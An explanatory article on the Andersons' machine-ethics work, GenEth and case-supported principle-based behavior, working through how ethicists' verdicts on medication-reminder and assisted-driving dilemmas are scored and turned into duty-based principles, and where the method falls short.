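# GenEth and Case-Supported Principle-Based Behavior for Robots

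## What GenEth was built to do

GenEth is a program that helps ethicists find a rule for choosing between two actions when moral considerations conflict. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, built it in the early 2010s. An ethicist enters example dilemmas with a verdict on each, and the program infers a general rule that agrees with all the verdicts so far. The Andersons wanted such rules for machines that deal with people, and *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) mentions healthcare, assisted driving, and search and rescue. They also proposed case-supported principle-based behavior (CPB), a design for a robot that uses such a rule to choose its next action.

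GenEth and case-supported principle-based behavior both belong to machine ethics, the attempt to build machines whose own choices follow ethical considerations. Computer ethics, an older subject, mostly concerns what people do with machines. Michael Anderson told the trade magazine ECN (2018) that his interest began around the turn of the century with a book about the making of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Much of what the film's murderous shipboard computer, HAL, could do no longer looked like science fiction to him, and he thought the film's makers "had gotten the ethics so wrong".

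Designers have mostly dealt with the problem by blocking particular bad behaviors in advance. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) object that this is ad hoc and often restricts a machine more than necessary. Bans can keep a machine from hurting people, but behaving well also includes helping them. The Andersons wanted the machine to have an explicit principle, open to inspection, that ranks its possible actions from better to worse. This required a moral theory precise enough to compute with.

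### Ross's duties and the missing procedure

The Andersons started with utilitarianism because it already looks like arithmetic. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes their program Jeremy, which takes ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person it affects (from 2 down to −2) and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results, and selects the action with the highest total. For example, an action with a middling chance of delighting one person and a high chance of mildly annoying another scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2.

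Anderson and colleagues judge a theory of right action by four tests. It should never imply that the same action is both right and wrong, it should give an answer in every dilemma, people should be able to follow it, and its answers should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They think utilitarianism can pass all but the last, because it would permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which most ethicists believe is wrong. Anderson and colleagues also reject Kant's categorical imperative, the demand that people act only in ways that everyone could adopt. They object that both theories rely on a single absolute duty, which has exceptions and hides the conflicts between obligations that make real decisions hard.

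This will not persuade a convinced utilitarian. The two sides dispute whether the case of the five is an exception to the theory or a case where intuition goes wrong, and the fourth test settles that question in favor of intuition from the start. The Andersons need the test, though, because their programs learn from ethicists' verdicts.

The theory they adopted comes from *The Right and the Good* (1930), by the British philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross held that people have several prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. His list, which he allowed others to amend, has seven: keeping promises (fidelity), making amends for wrongs (reparation), returning favors (gratitude), treating people as they deserve (justice), doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and improving oneself.

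Suppose someone has promised to help a friend move house at ten, and at half past nine an elderly neighbor falls and needs a lift to the hospital. Fidelity is a reason to help the friend, and beneficence is a reason to help the neighbor. Nearly everyone would drive to the hospital. The promise still matters, so the friend is owed a phone call and perhaps help on another day. Now suppose the neighbor only wants a lift to the shops. The same two duties conflict, but this time the promise should be kept. Ross's list of duties doesn't specify how serious the neighbor's need must be to outweigh the promise.

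Ross advised people to use intuition when duties conflict. Anderson and colleagues reply that this lets people rationalize whatever they feel like doing by declaring the convenient duty the most important one. They add that without a procedure for resolving conflicts, the theory can fail all four of their tests, because an action can be right under one duty and wrong under another. The theory then contradicts itself and gives no usable answer.

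The Andersons' solution relies on a claim Ross's defenders had already made, that in many cases it is obvious which duty should prevail. If so, someone could collect the obvious cases and look for a rule that fits them all. The Andersons modeled this approach on John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which goes back and forth between judgments about cases and general principles, using each to correct the other. They used a learning program to derive the principle from the cases. The plan depends on ethicists agreeing about enough cases.

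### MedEthEx and EthEl

MedEthEx, from 2006, was the first system to work this way. It advises health workers on whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen chose medicine partly because biomedical ethicists agree with one another more than ethicists in other applied fields do. They used three of the four duties in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy.

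They also fixed the scale for scoring each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. Trying again always scored −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scored +2 if the patient's decision was fully autonomous, and +1 if fear, pressure or false information had affected it. The system learned from the four cases below, where each number is the correct action's score minus the other action's score.

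| Case | The patient refuses | Correct action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A probably life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2 | A drug that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumor | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 3 | Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, in denial that he has cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
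| 4 | Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, out of resignation | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

MedEthEx produced a rule from these four cases and their mirror images. As Anderson and colleagues worded it, the rule is to challenge the patient's decision if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The dilemma is very small, with only 18 possible cases (three levels of harm, three of benefit, two of autonomy), and the rule covers the other 14 as well. The verdicts came from a textbook discussion by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, so no outside panel had checked them.

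The learning technique was inductive logic programming (ILP), which GenEth also uses. An ILP program receives examples of a relation, some marked true and some false. Here the relation is "this action is ethically preferable to that one". The program searches for logical rules that cover every true example and none of the false ones, and outputs them as conditions that a person can read.

A simpler method would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the results. Anderson and Anderson cite their earlier proof that fixed weights cannot give the right answer in every case, and the table shows why. Call the weights *h* for nonmaleficence, *b* for beneficence and *a* for autonomy. Case 3 comes out right only if *h* + *b* > *a*, and case 1 only if 3*a* > 4(*h* + *b*). Together these require 3*a* > 4*a*, so *a* must be negative, but then cases 2 and 4 contradict each other.

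However, the argument against weights depends on the scale, which makes it weaker than it looks. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 on autonomy instead of +2, weights of 2, 1 and 1.5 would reproduce all 18 verdicts. Anderson and Anderson's other reasons for using ILP do not depend on the scale. They say that ILP suits a field where agreed examples are scarce, and that its conditions can explain the choice, which the models of statistical methods such as support vector machines can hardly do.

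EthEl carried the MedEthEx principle into eldercare. It decided when to remind a patient to take medication and when to notify an overseer of a refusal. The same three duties applied, and notifying took the place of trying again. A prototype later ran on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. (The Andersons reused the name EthEl in 2015 for an imagined care-home robot with a wider set of tasks.)

### What GenEth stopped assuming

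In both earlier systems, the Andersons chose the duties and the range of scores before any learning began. In *GENETH*, a 2013 workshop paper, they concede that this biased the learning toward those duties. It also tied the method to one kind of problem, since a list of duties made for hospital care doesn't include staying in lane while driving.

GenEth starts with a fixed format for describing actions, but no list of duties and no fixed scale. In this format, actions have ethically relevant features, such as harm. Each feature is present or absent to some whole-number degree, and for each there is a duty either to minimize it or to maximize it. The features, the duties and the number of degrees all come from the sessions with the ethicist, and users can add or remove features later. GenEth is therefore only partly free of prior assumptions. A person has to supply the idea that autonomy matters,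 for example, and the format can't represent a consideration that can't be scored in whole numbers.

The Andersons first tested GenEth on the old EthEl question of when to notify an overseer, entering cases one at a time. The exchange led to the three familiar duties and to a principle that Anderson and Anderson report as equivalent to the old one for this dilemma. They then entered a new case, in which the patient does not respond to the reminder at all. It contradicted an earlier verdict until they added a fourth duty, to maximize interaction. The rediscovery counts for less than the extension because the Andersons knew what they were looking for. The extension shows the practical gain, since MedEthEx had a fixed list of duties and could not have added a fourth without a redesign.

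### A tool for ethicists and a design for robots

GenEth and CPB are easy to confuse, partly because the 2014 and 2015 papers share long passages, the same driving example and the same trial with five ethicists. (The trial therefore counts once as evidence, though it appears twice in print.)

Ethicists use GenEth before anyone deploys a robot, entering cases and getting back a principle. CPB concerns how the robot then chooses its actions. Whenever the robot has to decide what to do next, it scores each available action on the duties in the current situation, sorts the actions by the principle and takes one from the highest-ranked group. The Andersons' project website, Machine Ethics, divides the work into four steps: establish cases on which people agree, determine the features and duties in them, synthesize a principle, and put the principle into a system. GenEth supports the second and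 third steps. CPB covers all four, but its contribution is the fourth.

CPB could work without GenEth. It requires a principle drawn from agreed cases, and Anderson and Anderson call a method for discovering one helpful. In a small enough domain, a committee might manage to work out the principle by hand. The separation also matters for finding faults. A robot with a sound principle will still choose badly if it misjudges how much pain a patient will be in without a pill. Poor cases from the ethicists lead to a poor principle, which the robot will follow even with perfect information.

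### Publications and software

Several of the papers share a title, so it helps to tell them apart by year. Machine Ethics dates Jeremy to 2004, MedEthEx to 2006 and the GenEth project to 2012–14. The 2013 workshop paper works through the medication example. The fuller account, by Anderson and Anderson (2014), appeared on 19 June 2014 in the proceedings of AAAI, a leading artificial intelligence conference. It added the driving example and the trial.

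The CPB papers appeared mostly in 2015. Anderson and Anderson (2015) presented the proposal at a workshop in Austin on 25 January. *Toward ensuring ethical behavior from autonomous systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) appeared in the journal *Industrial Robot* on 15 June, and *Case-Supported Principle-Based Behavior Paradigm* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) appeared as a book chapter the same year.

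Journal versions followed in 2018. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2018) presented the program in the robotics journal *Paladyn* that November. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz) applied CPB to a simulated robot and a physical one. It came out in 2018 and is in a 2019 volume of the *Proceedings of the IEEE*. "Value-driven agent" is the later name for a machine that works by CPB. The term appears again in a 2018 preprint, later published in *AI and Ethics* as *Representation, justification, and explanation in a value-driven agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2020). That paper recasts the agent's decisions as formal arguments for and against each action, which can be used to explain why the agent chose one action over another.

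The program is probably no longer available. The 2014 and 2015 papers give a University of Hartford web address for a free version for Apple's OS X, but the project website now lists GenEth among its past work without offering a download. Franz, the company behind the Lisp programming system the Andersons used to write the software, has a *GenEth* page that points to a short demonstration video. Even if a copy could be found, one built for a 2014 Mac might not run on a current one. With patience, readers can still check the medication and driving examples by hand, because the papers print the cases and the resulting principles.

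## How a dilemma is turned into numbers

GenEth stores a dilemma as whole numbers and lists of whole numbers. Its format has five parts: features, duties, actions, cases and principles. Each part after the first is made from the one before it.

A feature is something about an action that counts for or against it, such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. GenEth records each feature as an integer, which is positive if the action has the feature and negative if the action lacks it. The integer is further from zero when the feature is more strongly present or absent.

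GenEth also represents the duty to maximize or minimize a feature as an integer, which is positive when the action satisfies the duty, negative when the action violates it and zero when the duty isn't involved. This integer equals the feature's score if the duty is to maximize the feature, and the negative of that score if the duty is to minimize it.

Anderson and Anderson's 2013 medication example shows why the sign has to change between harm and the duty to minimize it. A patient refuses a drug and will come to harm without it, and the machine can either notify an overseer or not. If the machine does not notify the overseer, harm is present, so the feature scores +1, but the machine violates its duty to minimize harm, so the duty scores −1. If it does notify the overseer, harm scores −1 and the duty scores +1.

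After the reversal, a higher score is better for every duty, so the program can compare two actions without checking which duties are to be maximized and which minimized. It also doesn't matter whether a duty is worded as maximizing something or minimizing its opposite. In 2013, the medication example included a duty to maximize interaction with the patient. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) lists a duty to minimize non-interaction for a later eldercare robot. An action that scores +1 for interaction scores −1 for non-interaction, and the reversal changes that −1 to +1.

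GenEth represents an action as a list of duty scores in a fixed order. A case compares two actions. GenEth stores it as a list of differentials, which it calculates by subtracting one action's scores from the other's, duty by duty. In a positive case, it subtracts the less preferable action's scores from those of the preferable one, and in a negative case it does the reverse.

### The six driving cases

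Anderson and Anderson's most detailed example is about whether an assisted-driving car should take control when the driver is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. They use five duties, in this order: preventing collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. All five are duties to maximize, so no signs need reversing.

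| Case | Situation | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Preferable | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An object is ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | The driver speeds to get a passenger to a hospital, which is the GPS destination | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
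| 4 | The driver, alone, starts to brake for a hay bale and can't change lanes, and a car close behind will run into the back | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5 | The driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6 | A person is in front of the car, and the driver can't change lanes and hasn't begun to brake | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

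Case 4 makes a good worked example because both of its actions end in a collision. If the driver brakes, the car behind hits him. If the car takes over, it presumably drives into the hay. Taking control is the preferable action, so its scores come first in the subtraction:

- Preventing collision: −1 − (−2) = 1
- Staying in lane: 0 − 0 = 0
- Respecting autonomy: −1 − 1 = −2
- Keeping to the speed limit: 0 − 0 = 0
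- Preventing imminent harm: 2 − (−2) = 4

The positive case is therefore (1, 0, −2, 0, 4). Taking control does slightly better on collision and much better on harm, but worse on autonomy. Swapping the actions flips every sign and gives the negative case (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), which GenEth uses as an example of a pair whose first action is *not* preferable. In this way, six verdicts yield twelve training examples.

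The subtraction discards some information. In Case 1, both actions score 1 on collision and −1 on staying in lane, so those duties cancel out and only autonomy remains. A drive on an empty road where only the driver's wish to drive is at stake would produce the same case. This is mostly harmless, since a consideration that applies equally to both actions is no reason to choose either. However, some people may think that a driver's autonomy matters less in an emergency, even when both options are equally dangerous, and differentials cannot express that view.

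Subtraction also treats all steps on the scale as equal. The differential is 1 both for a minor crash instead of a serious one (−1 against −2) and for no crash at stake instead of a minor one (0 against −1). If ethicists think one of those steps matters more, they have to stretch the scale so that this step has a larger differential.

Taking control always scores −1 for autonomy and leaving the driver alone always scores 1, whether the driver is swerving around an obstacle or about to run someone over. The autonomy differential is therefore 2 when leaving the driver in control comes first and −2 when taking control comes first. In this dilemma, it only identifies which action is which, and nothing else in the differentials does so.

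### The general form of a principle

With these six cases entered, GenEth allows scores from −2 to 2 for collision, speed and harm, and from −1 to 1 for lane and autonomy. (No action in the table scores 2 on collision, but the range has to be the same on both sides of zero.) Differentials can therefore take nine values for three of the duties and five for the other two, giving 9 × 9 × 9 × 5 × 5 = 18,225 possible combinations. The ethicist's verdicts cover only twelve of these, though many would never come up on a road. Anderson and Anderson argue on general grounds that nobody could list every preference, and that a rule must replace the list.

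They call this rule a principle and write it as p(a₁, a₂), which is true if action a₁ is ethically preferable to action a₂. With Δd for the differential on a duty and v for a lower bound, the general form is:

> p(a₁, a₂) is true if
> (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁)
> or …
> or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

Here *n* is the number of duties and *m* is the number of clauses, each shown in brackets. A clause holds if every differential is at least its lower bound, and the principle is true if at least one clause holds. GenEth stores each clause as a list of lower bounds and the principle as a list of those lists.

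One clause of the principle learned from the six driving cases requires a differential of at least 1 on the speed limit and at least −1 on harm, and is written as (−4, −2, −2, 1, −1). The first three numbers are the lowest values possible, so they exclude nothing. In Case 5, where the driver speeds for no reason, the differentials for taking control over leaving the driver alone are 4 on the speed limit and 0 on harm, so the clause holds and the car may take over. In Case 3, the hospital run, the differentials are (0, 0, −2, 2, −2). The speed condition holds, but −2 on harm is below −1, so this clause does not justify taking control.

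Dennis and Fisher (2018) describe a principle geometrically in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. Each duty is one dimension of a space, each pair of actions is a point in it, and the inequalities divide the space into regions where one action or the other is preferable.

GenEth's clauses contain only lower bounds, so raising a differential can never make a true clause false. An action therefore can't become less preferred by doing better on a duty. This is a mild ethical assumption. It rules out duties that someone can overdo, such as reminding a patient so often that it becomes nagging, unless the harm counts under a different duty.

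Within that limit, the form is very flexible. Suppose two duties have differentials from −2 to 2, and an ethicist thinks the first action is preferable whenever the differentials add up to at least 1. Four clauses express this exactly, with lower bounds of (−1, 2), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −1). Clauses can express any weighted sum with positive weights in the same way, as long as the scale is finite. So the Andersons lost no expressive power by rejecting fixed weights, although a principle equivalent to a weighted sum over many duties could need a great many clauses.

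### Who is affected

This format represents an action only by its duty scores, and Anderson and Anderson hold that these scores are all that characterizes it from the perspective of ethics. On this view, two actions with the same scores are ethically identical, whatever the agent intended and whoever gains or loses. Anything else that matters ethically has to be represented as a feature before it can count.

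Anderson and Anderson anticipate the objection that a flat list of numbers is too simple to represent ethical dilemmas. J. R. Quinlan, a machine learning researcher, had identified two weaknesses in such lists. Every object needs a value for each of a fixed set of attributes, and rules can refer only to those attributes. Anderson and Anderson reply that GenEth's set is not fixed, because features and their ranges grow and shrink with the cases. They add that ethical principles do not seem to need anything beyond the features, such as higher-order relationships between them.

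The driving cases give some reason to doubt this. The car overrides the driver to protect a pedestrian in Case 6, but in Case 4 it does so largely to protect the driver, and perhaps also the people in the car behind. Many people think a competent adult has more right to take risks with his own life than with a stranger's, so they would find the case for intervening stronger in Case 6. The scores give the opposite result. The autonomy differential is −2 in both cases, but the harm differential is 4 in Case 4 and only 2 in Case 6. Anderson and Anderson give no reason for scoring harm to the pedestrian lower. Even with different scores, a single harm column could not show whether the person at risk is the person whose autonomy is at stake.

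The format allows a user to fix this case by splitting the feature into harm to the driver and harm to others. Other systems have made similar splits. Dennis and Fisher point out that ETHAN, a program for unmanned aircraft, has separate features for colliding with people and colliding with aircraft, although both concern safety. They say that researchers in the field don't understand what makes a feature suitable, or whether a general feature like safety should be split according to whose safety is at stake. Each split also adds a column, so the ethicist needs more cases to establish how the new duty weighs against the old ones.

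The number of people affected has no column either, although Jeremy, the Andersons' utilitarian program, counted them. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) discusses GenEth alongside the Moral Machine, an MIT project that collected the public's judgments on crashes involving autonomous vehicles. The project examined preferences for saving more lives, protecting passengers and favoring some ages over others. None of these appears among GenEth's five driving duties.

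### Time and probability as meta-features

GenEth does not represent probability or time. Anderson and Anderson defend this by saying that both are "meta-features", which affect the values of features, rather than features themselves. In their view, a principle should contain only the ethically relevant features and how they relate to one another. The parts of the system that supply the scores should determine a feature's value at a given moment and how likely that value is to be right.

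They allow one possible exception. A clause might have its own probability, reflecting how large a majority of ethicists agreed on the cases behind it. That probability would measure confidence in a verdict, not the chance that a patient comes to harm.

The reply works fairly well for time. In the Nao robot prototype that Anderson and Anderson describe, an overseer entered the most harm a missed dose could do and the number of hours until that harm would happen. The robot then adjusted its duty scores as the hours passed, so the principle did not have to include hours.

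The scoring works less well when one option can wait. Suppose a robot can fetch a resident a drink or deliver a message that will be useless in five minutes. The drink would do slightly more good, so on current scores the robot should fetch it. But the robot could do both if it delivered the message first. Anderson and Anderson raised this problem in 2013 and left it for future research. The scoring component could lower the drink's score because it can wait, but then the score would no longer measure how much good the drink does.

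Probability is even harder to represent in the scores. In Case 3 the car's evidence is a GPS destination, and the driver could be carrying a dying passenger or could be a surgeon late for work. Anderson and Anderson explain the exemption by saying that speeding should be prevented unless there is a chance that it is an attempt to save a life. The score of 1 for preventing harm therefore stands for a possibility. In Case 6 the car gets the same score for saving a pedestrian whom it will otherwise almost certainly hit. Because the scores are the same, the principle has to treat the possible harm and the almost certain harm alike.

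GenEth's scale uses whole numbers, so someone has to decide how to convert a chance of harm into one. Jeremy multiplied the severity of the harm by its likelihood, so the worst outcome (−2) at the lowest likelihood (0.2) came to −0.4. That must become either 0 or −1. Rounding to 0 ignores a small risk of something terrible, while rounding to −1 equates that risk with a certain but moderate harm. The choice is an ethical judgment about risk, on which reasonable people disagree.

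This is the main drawback of the meta-features reply. It keeps the principle short and readable by moving some of the ethics into components that appear only to measure things. The ethicists' verdicts don't cover those components, so an ethicist could approve every clause and every case without learning that the robot rounds small risks down to zero. The Andersons' earlier programs had a similar gap. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) notes that *W.D.*, a 2004 system based on Ross's duties, relied on the user to score each action on each duty.

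Dennis and Fisher also favor separating judgment from measurement, but at a different point. In their design, an "ethical arbiter" makes the decision, and a set of "evidential reasoners" each report on one feature. The reports could cover how certain and how severe an effect is, which people would suffer it, and how many. The arbiter could then use explicit rules, which ethicists could inspect, to weigh the risk and the number of people. Dennis and Fisher had not yet built the system, and they call this kind of evidence-gathering a particularly under-explored part of the field. They observe that existing case studies either use very simple methods or assume that the right information comes from somewhere. To use such reports, GenEth would need several numbers for each feature instead of one, and ethicists would have to judge far more cases.

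## How the dialogue with an ethicist draws out features and duties

A GenEth session begins with a dilemma, two possible actions and a principle that is true of every pair of actions, so it ranks no action above another. In their 2013 paper, Anderson and Anderson go step by step through a session whose dilemma is whether a medication-reminding system should notify an overseer when a patient refuses a drug.

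### Harm, benefit and autonomy

In the opening case, the patient refuses to take the drug and will come to harm unless he takes it at a particular time. The ethicist judges that the right action is to notify, and identifies harm as the relevant feature because not notifying involves it.

GenEth guesses the duty from where the feature appears. If the preferable action has the feature, or the other action lacks it, GenEth proposes a duty to maximize it. In the reverse situation, it proposes a duty to minimize it. Here the worse action has the harm, so GenEth proposes a duty to minimize harm, and the ethicist confirms it. The program then sets the smallest scale that can express the difference, −1 to +1. The differential is 2, or −2 in the negative case. GenEth raises the lower bound until the negative case fails. With Δharm for the differential on the duty to minimize harm, the principle is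 now:

> Δharm ≥ −1

The principle correctly covers the positive case and excludes the negative one. But it is so loose that it also makes notifying preferable when the two actions are equal on harm, or even when notifying is one degree worse. Anderson and Anderson say that verdicts on untested cases are only provisional, and use a similar one-duty example to show why.

GenEth next prompts the ethicist for a case in which *not* notifying is preferable. The ethicist describes a case where the patient doesn't want to take a drug at the set time, though it would make him a little more comfortable. This case introduces a new feature, benefit. The preferable action lacks it, so GenEth proposes a duty to minimize benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and GenEth changes the duty to maximizing benefit.

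With the guess rejected, the preferable action is not notifying, which does worse on benefit, the only duty involved so far. GenEth requires the preferable action to do better on at least one duty. A wider scale for benefit would not help, since any amount of benefit favors notifying. GenEth therefore prompts the ethicist for another feature that favors not notifying, and the ethicist supplies respect for the patient's autonomy.

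The program then returns the ethicist to the harm case, and the ethicist decides that autonomy was at stake there too. In both cases notifying scores −1 on autonomy and not notifying scores +1. Listing the differentials in the order harm, benefit, autonomy, the harm case is (2, 0, −2) and the small-benefit case is (0, −2, 2). GenEth produces:

> Δharm ≥ 1
> or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1)

The harm case satisfies the first line and the small-benefit case satisfies the second. Their mirror images, (−2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, −2), satisfy neither. Anderson and Anderson label this a relation between "notify" and "do not notify", in that order, but it only works as a relation between any first action and any second, because not notifying has to come first in the small-benefit case.

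### A wider scale for benefit

Benefit is now a duty, but it doesn't appear in the principle. GenEth prompts the ethicist for a case in which the preferable action provides more benefit. The ethicist describes a drug that would make debilitating symptoms vanish. The patient again doesn't want it at the set time, but this time the ethicist judges that notifying is preferable.

On the existing scale, notifying scores +1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, exactly as it did when the benefit was small. The two cases have identical scores and opposite verdicts. GenEth reports a contradiction and asks the ethicist either to change a verdict or to find a difference between the cases. The ethicist decides that benefit needs a wider scale, from −2 to +2, and gives notifying +2 and not notifying −2 in the new case. Its differentials become (0, 4, −2), while the small-benefit case keeps its old scores.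 The principle is now:

> Δharm ≥ 1
> or Δbenefit ≥ 3
> or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1)

The new case passes on benefit alone. If notifying comes first in the small-benefit case, the differentials are (0, 2, −2), which are too low on benefit for the second line and too low on autonomy for the third. Reversing the actions in the new case gives (0, −4, 2), which fails because the benefit differential of −4 is below −3. The principle therefore gives the right verdict in all three cases.

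The ethicist could have avoided the contradiction by scoring debilitating symptoms as harm. Notifying would then have scored +1 on harm, and the previous principle would already have given the right verdict. GenEth leaves the user to decide whether relief from bad symptoms is a large benefit or the prevention of a harm.

### The patient who does not respond

Anderson and Anderson then enter a case from outside their earlier research. The drug would again bring a small benefit, but the patient "refuses to respond, one way or the other." The verdict is to notify, because the overseer needs to know that the patient isn't responding. On the existing features, this case has the same scores as the small-benefit case, where the verdict was not to notify.

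This time the ethicist finds a difference in kind: interaction is absent. GenEth infers a duty to maximize interaction, and the ethicist supplies scores for it. With interaction added at the end, notifying scores (0, 1, −1, 1) and not notifying scores (0, −1, 1, −1), so the case is (0, 2, −2, 2). The final principle is:

> Δharm ≥ 1
> or Δinteraction ≥ 1
> or Δbenefit ≥ 3
> or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δinteraction ≥ −1)

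| Case | Preferable action | Differentials (harm, benefit, autonomy, interaction) | Clause satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the drug would cause harm | Notify | (2, 0, −2, 0) | Harm |
| Missing it would cost a small benefit | Do not notify | (0, −2, 2, 0) | The four-part clause |
| Missing it would cost a considerable benefit | Notify | (0, 4, −2, 0) | Benefit |
| Small benefit, and the patient is silent | Notify | (0, 2, −2, 2) | Interaction |

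Reversing the signs gives the four negative cases, and none of them satisfies any clause. (Anderson and Anderson print full scores only for the silent patient. The others follow from their account of the session, with 0 for any duty it doesn't mention.)

The interaction clause is easy to leave out. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson list interaction among the features for medication reminding, but they print the earlier three-clause principle, which omits it. Under that principle, not notifying is preferable when a patient is silent about a drug of small benefit. In the paper's scenario, a care-home resident ignores a robot's second reminder and the robot tells a nurse. This scenario doesn't reveal the omission, because the resident will soon be in much pain without the drug, so the harm clause is enough to justify telling the nurse.

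### The rules behind the prompts

If two cases have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts, GenEth prompts the ethicist, who must change a verdict, add a feature or widen a scale. GenEth also requires the preferable action to do better than the other on at least one duty.

The last rule sounds like ethical common sense, and the form of a principle also requires it. If the preferable action does no better on any duty, the positive case's differentials are all zero or negative, and the negative case's are all zero or positive. Clauses set only lower bounds on differentials, so any clause that accepts the positive case also accepts the negative one, and no principle could be both complete and consistent.

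The same reasoning shows that cases can conflict without being identical. An ethicist might rule against notifying when the benefit is small, with differentials of (0, 2, −2), and then rule in favor of notifying when the benefit is smaller still, with differentials of (0, 1, −2). The two cases have different scores, and notifying does better on benefit, so neither rule is broken. But any clause that accepts the second case also accepts the first, which is a negative case. Anderson and Anderson describe a check only for identical cases, so a user might discover this conflict only when the program fails to find a principle.

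GenEth also suggests adding cases with the opposite verdict from an existing one, cases that contradict earlier ones, and cases with duties or combinations of duties that the principle doesn't yet cover. The medication session stops before covering all the combinations. No case sets harm against interaction, and the final principle has separate clauses for each, so if one action is better on harm and the other on interaction, the principle makes each preferable to the other. Another case could fix this if someone thinks to enter it or follows the program's suggestion.

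Contradictions are only one way that features enter. In the driving session that Anderson and Anderson describe in 2014, the ethicist lists preventing collision, staying in lane and respecting autonomy for the very first case, although only autonomy distinguishes the two actions. The hospital run adds speed and imminent harm. The scales for collision and harm widen for the hay-bale case, even though it doesn't contradict any earlier case. The choice of features therefore depends largely on the ethicist's own sense of what matters. The checks ensure that the features can separate the verdicts entered so far, but not that they include every feature that matters.

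### How closely the new principle matches the old one

Anderson and Anderson present the three-clause principle as a validation of GenEth. They say the principle gives responses equivalent to those of the 2006 MedEthEx principle, and that GenEth also worked out the duties and scales. They add in a footnote that the new dilemma differs slightly and doesn't need as wide a scale for autonomy.

The 2006 rule never allowed a challenge to a fully autonomous refusal. The three-clause principle drops that restriction and favors notifying whenever doing so would prevent harm or bring considerable benefit.

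Applying both principles to the 18 cases from 2006, with notifying in place of challenging the patient, shows how much this changes. The principles agree on all nine cases in which the refusal is less than fully autonomous. In the other nine, the old principle always favors accepting the refusal, while the new one favors notifying in seven, including the case of a patient who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds.

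The new principle may still be right. Telling a nurse about a refusal is milder than pressing a patient to change his mind, so it may be justified even when the patient has thought the decision through. But that is a substantive ethical judgment that none of the session's cases tests. The session recovered the old rule for patients whose refusals are less than fully autonomous.

### Several repairs for one contradiction

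The case of the silent patient shows how much depends on the ethicist's answer. GenEth correctly detected that the scores were missing a distinction. The ethicist chose interaction, which added a fourth duty, but at least two other answers would have removed the contradiction without adding one.

One way to resolve the conflict between the two cases is to change the autonomy scores. Anderson and Anderson score notifying about the silent patient as a violation of autonomy, as if he had refused, but he has expressed no wish for the system to override. If autonomy is not involved, both actions score 0 on it and the differentials are (0, 2, 0). These no longer match the differentials of the small-benefit case, so GenEth could fit all four verdicts with three duties by adjusting the clauses.

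The other answer is that silence may mean the patient is ill. Not notifying then risks harm, and if the ethicist scores that risk as one degree of harm, the three-clause principle already favors notifying. This seems closer to why a nurse would want to know. But it requires putting a probability into the harm score, which brings rounding problems.

All three answers fit the original four cases, so those cases don't show which is correct, but the answers can lead to different actions in a fifth. Suppose a lonely patient clearly refuses a drug of small benefit, and notifying the overseer would bring a nurse to his room for a chat. If the visit scores the same on interaction as notifying did for the silent patient, the final principle favors notifying despite the refusal. Under either of the other answers, this is another small-benefit case, and the system should leave him alone.

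### What keeps out an ad hoc feature

An ethicist can remove any contradiction by adding a feature. Even if the verdicts in a list of cases are arbitrary, the ethicist can invent a separate feature for each case. The preferable action in that case scores +1 on the feature, the other action scores −1, and both actions score 0 in every other case. A principle with one clause per feature, each requiring a differential of at least 1, then covers every positive case and no negative ones. It also passes the published checks, since each preferable action does better on one duty. But the principle only restates the verdicts, and it offers no guidance on a new case unless someone scores that case's actions on one of the invented features.

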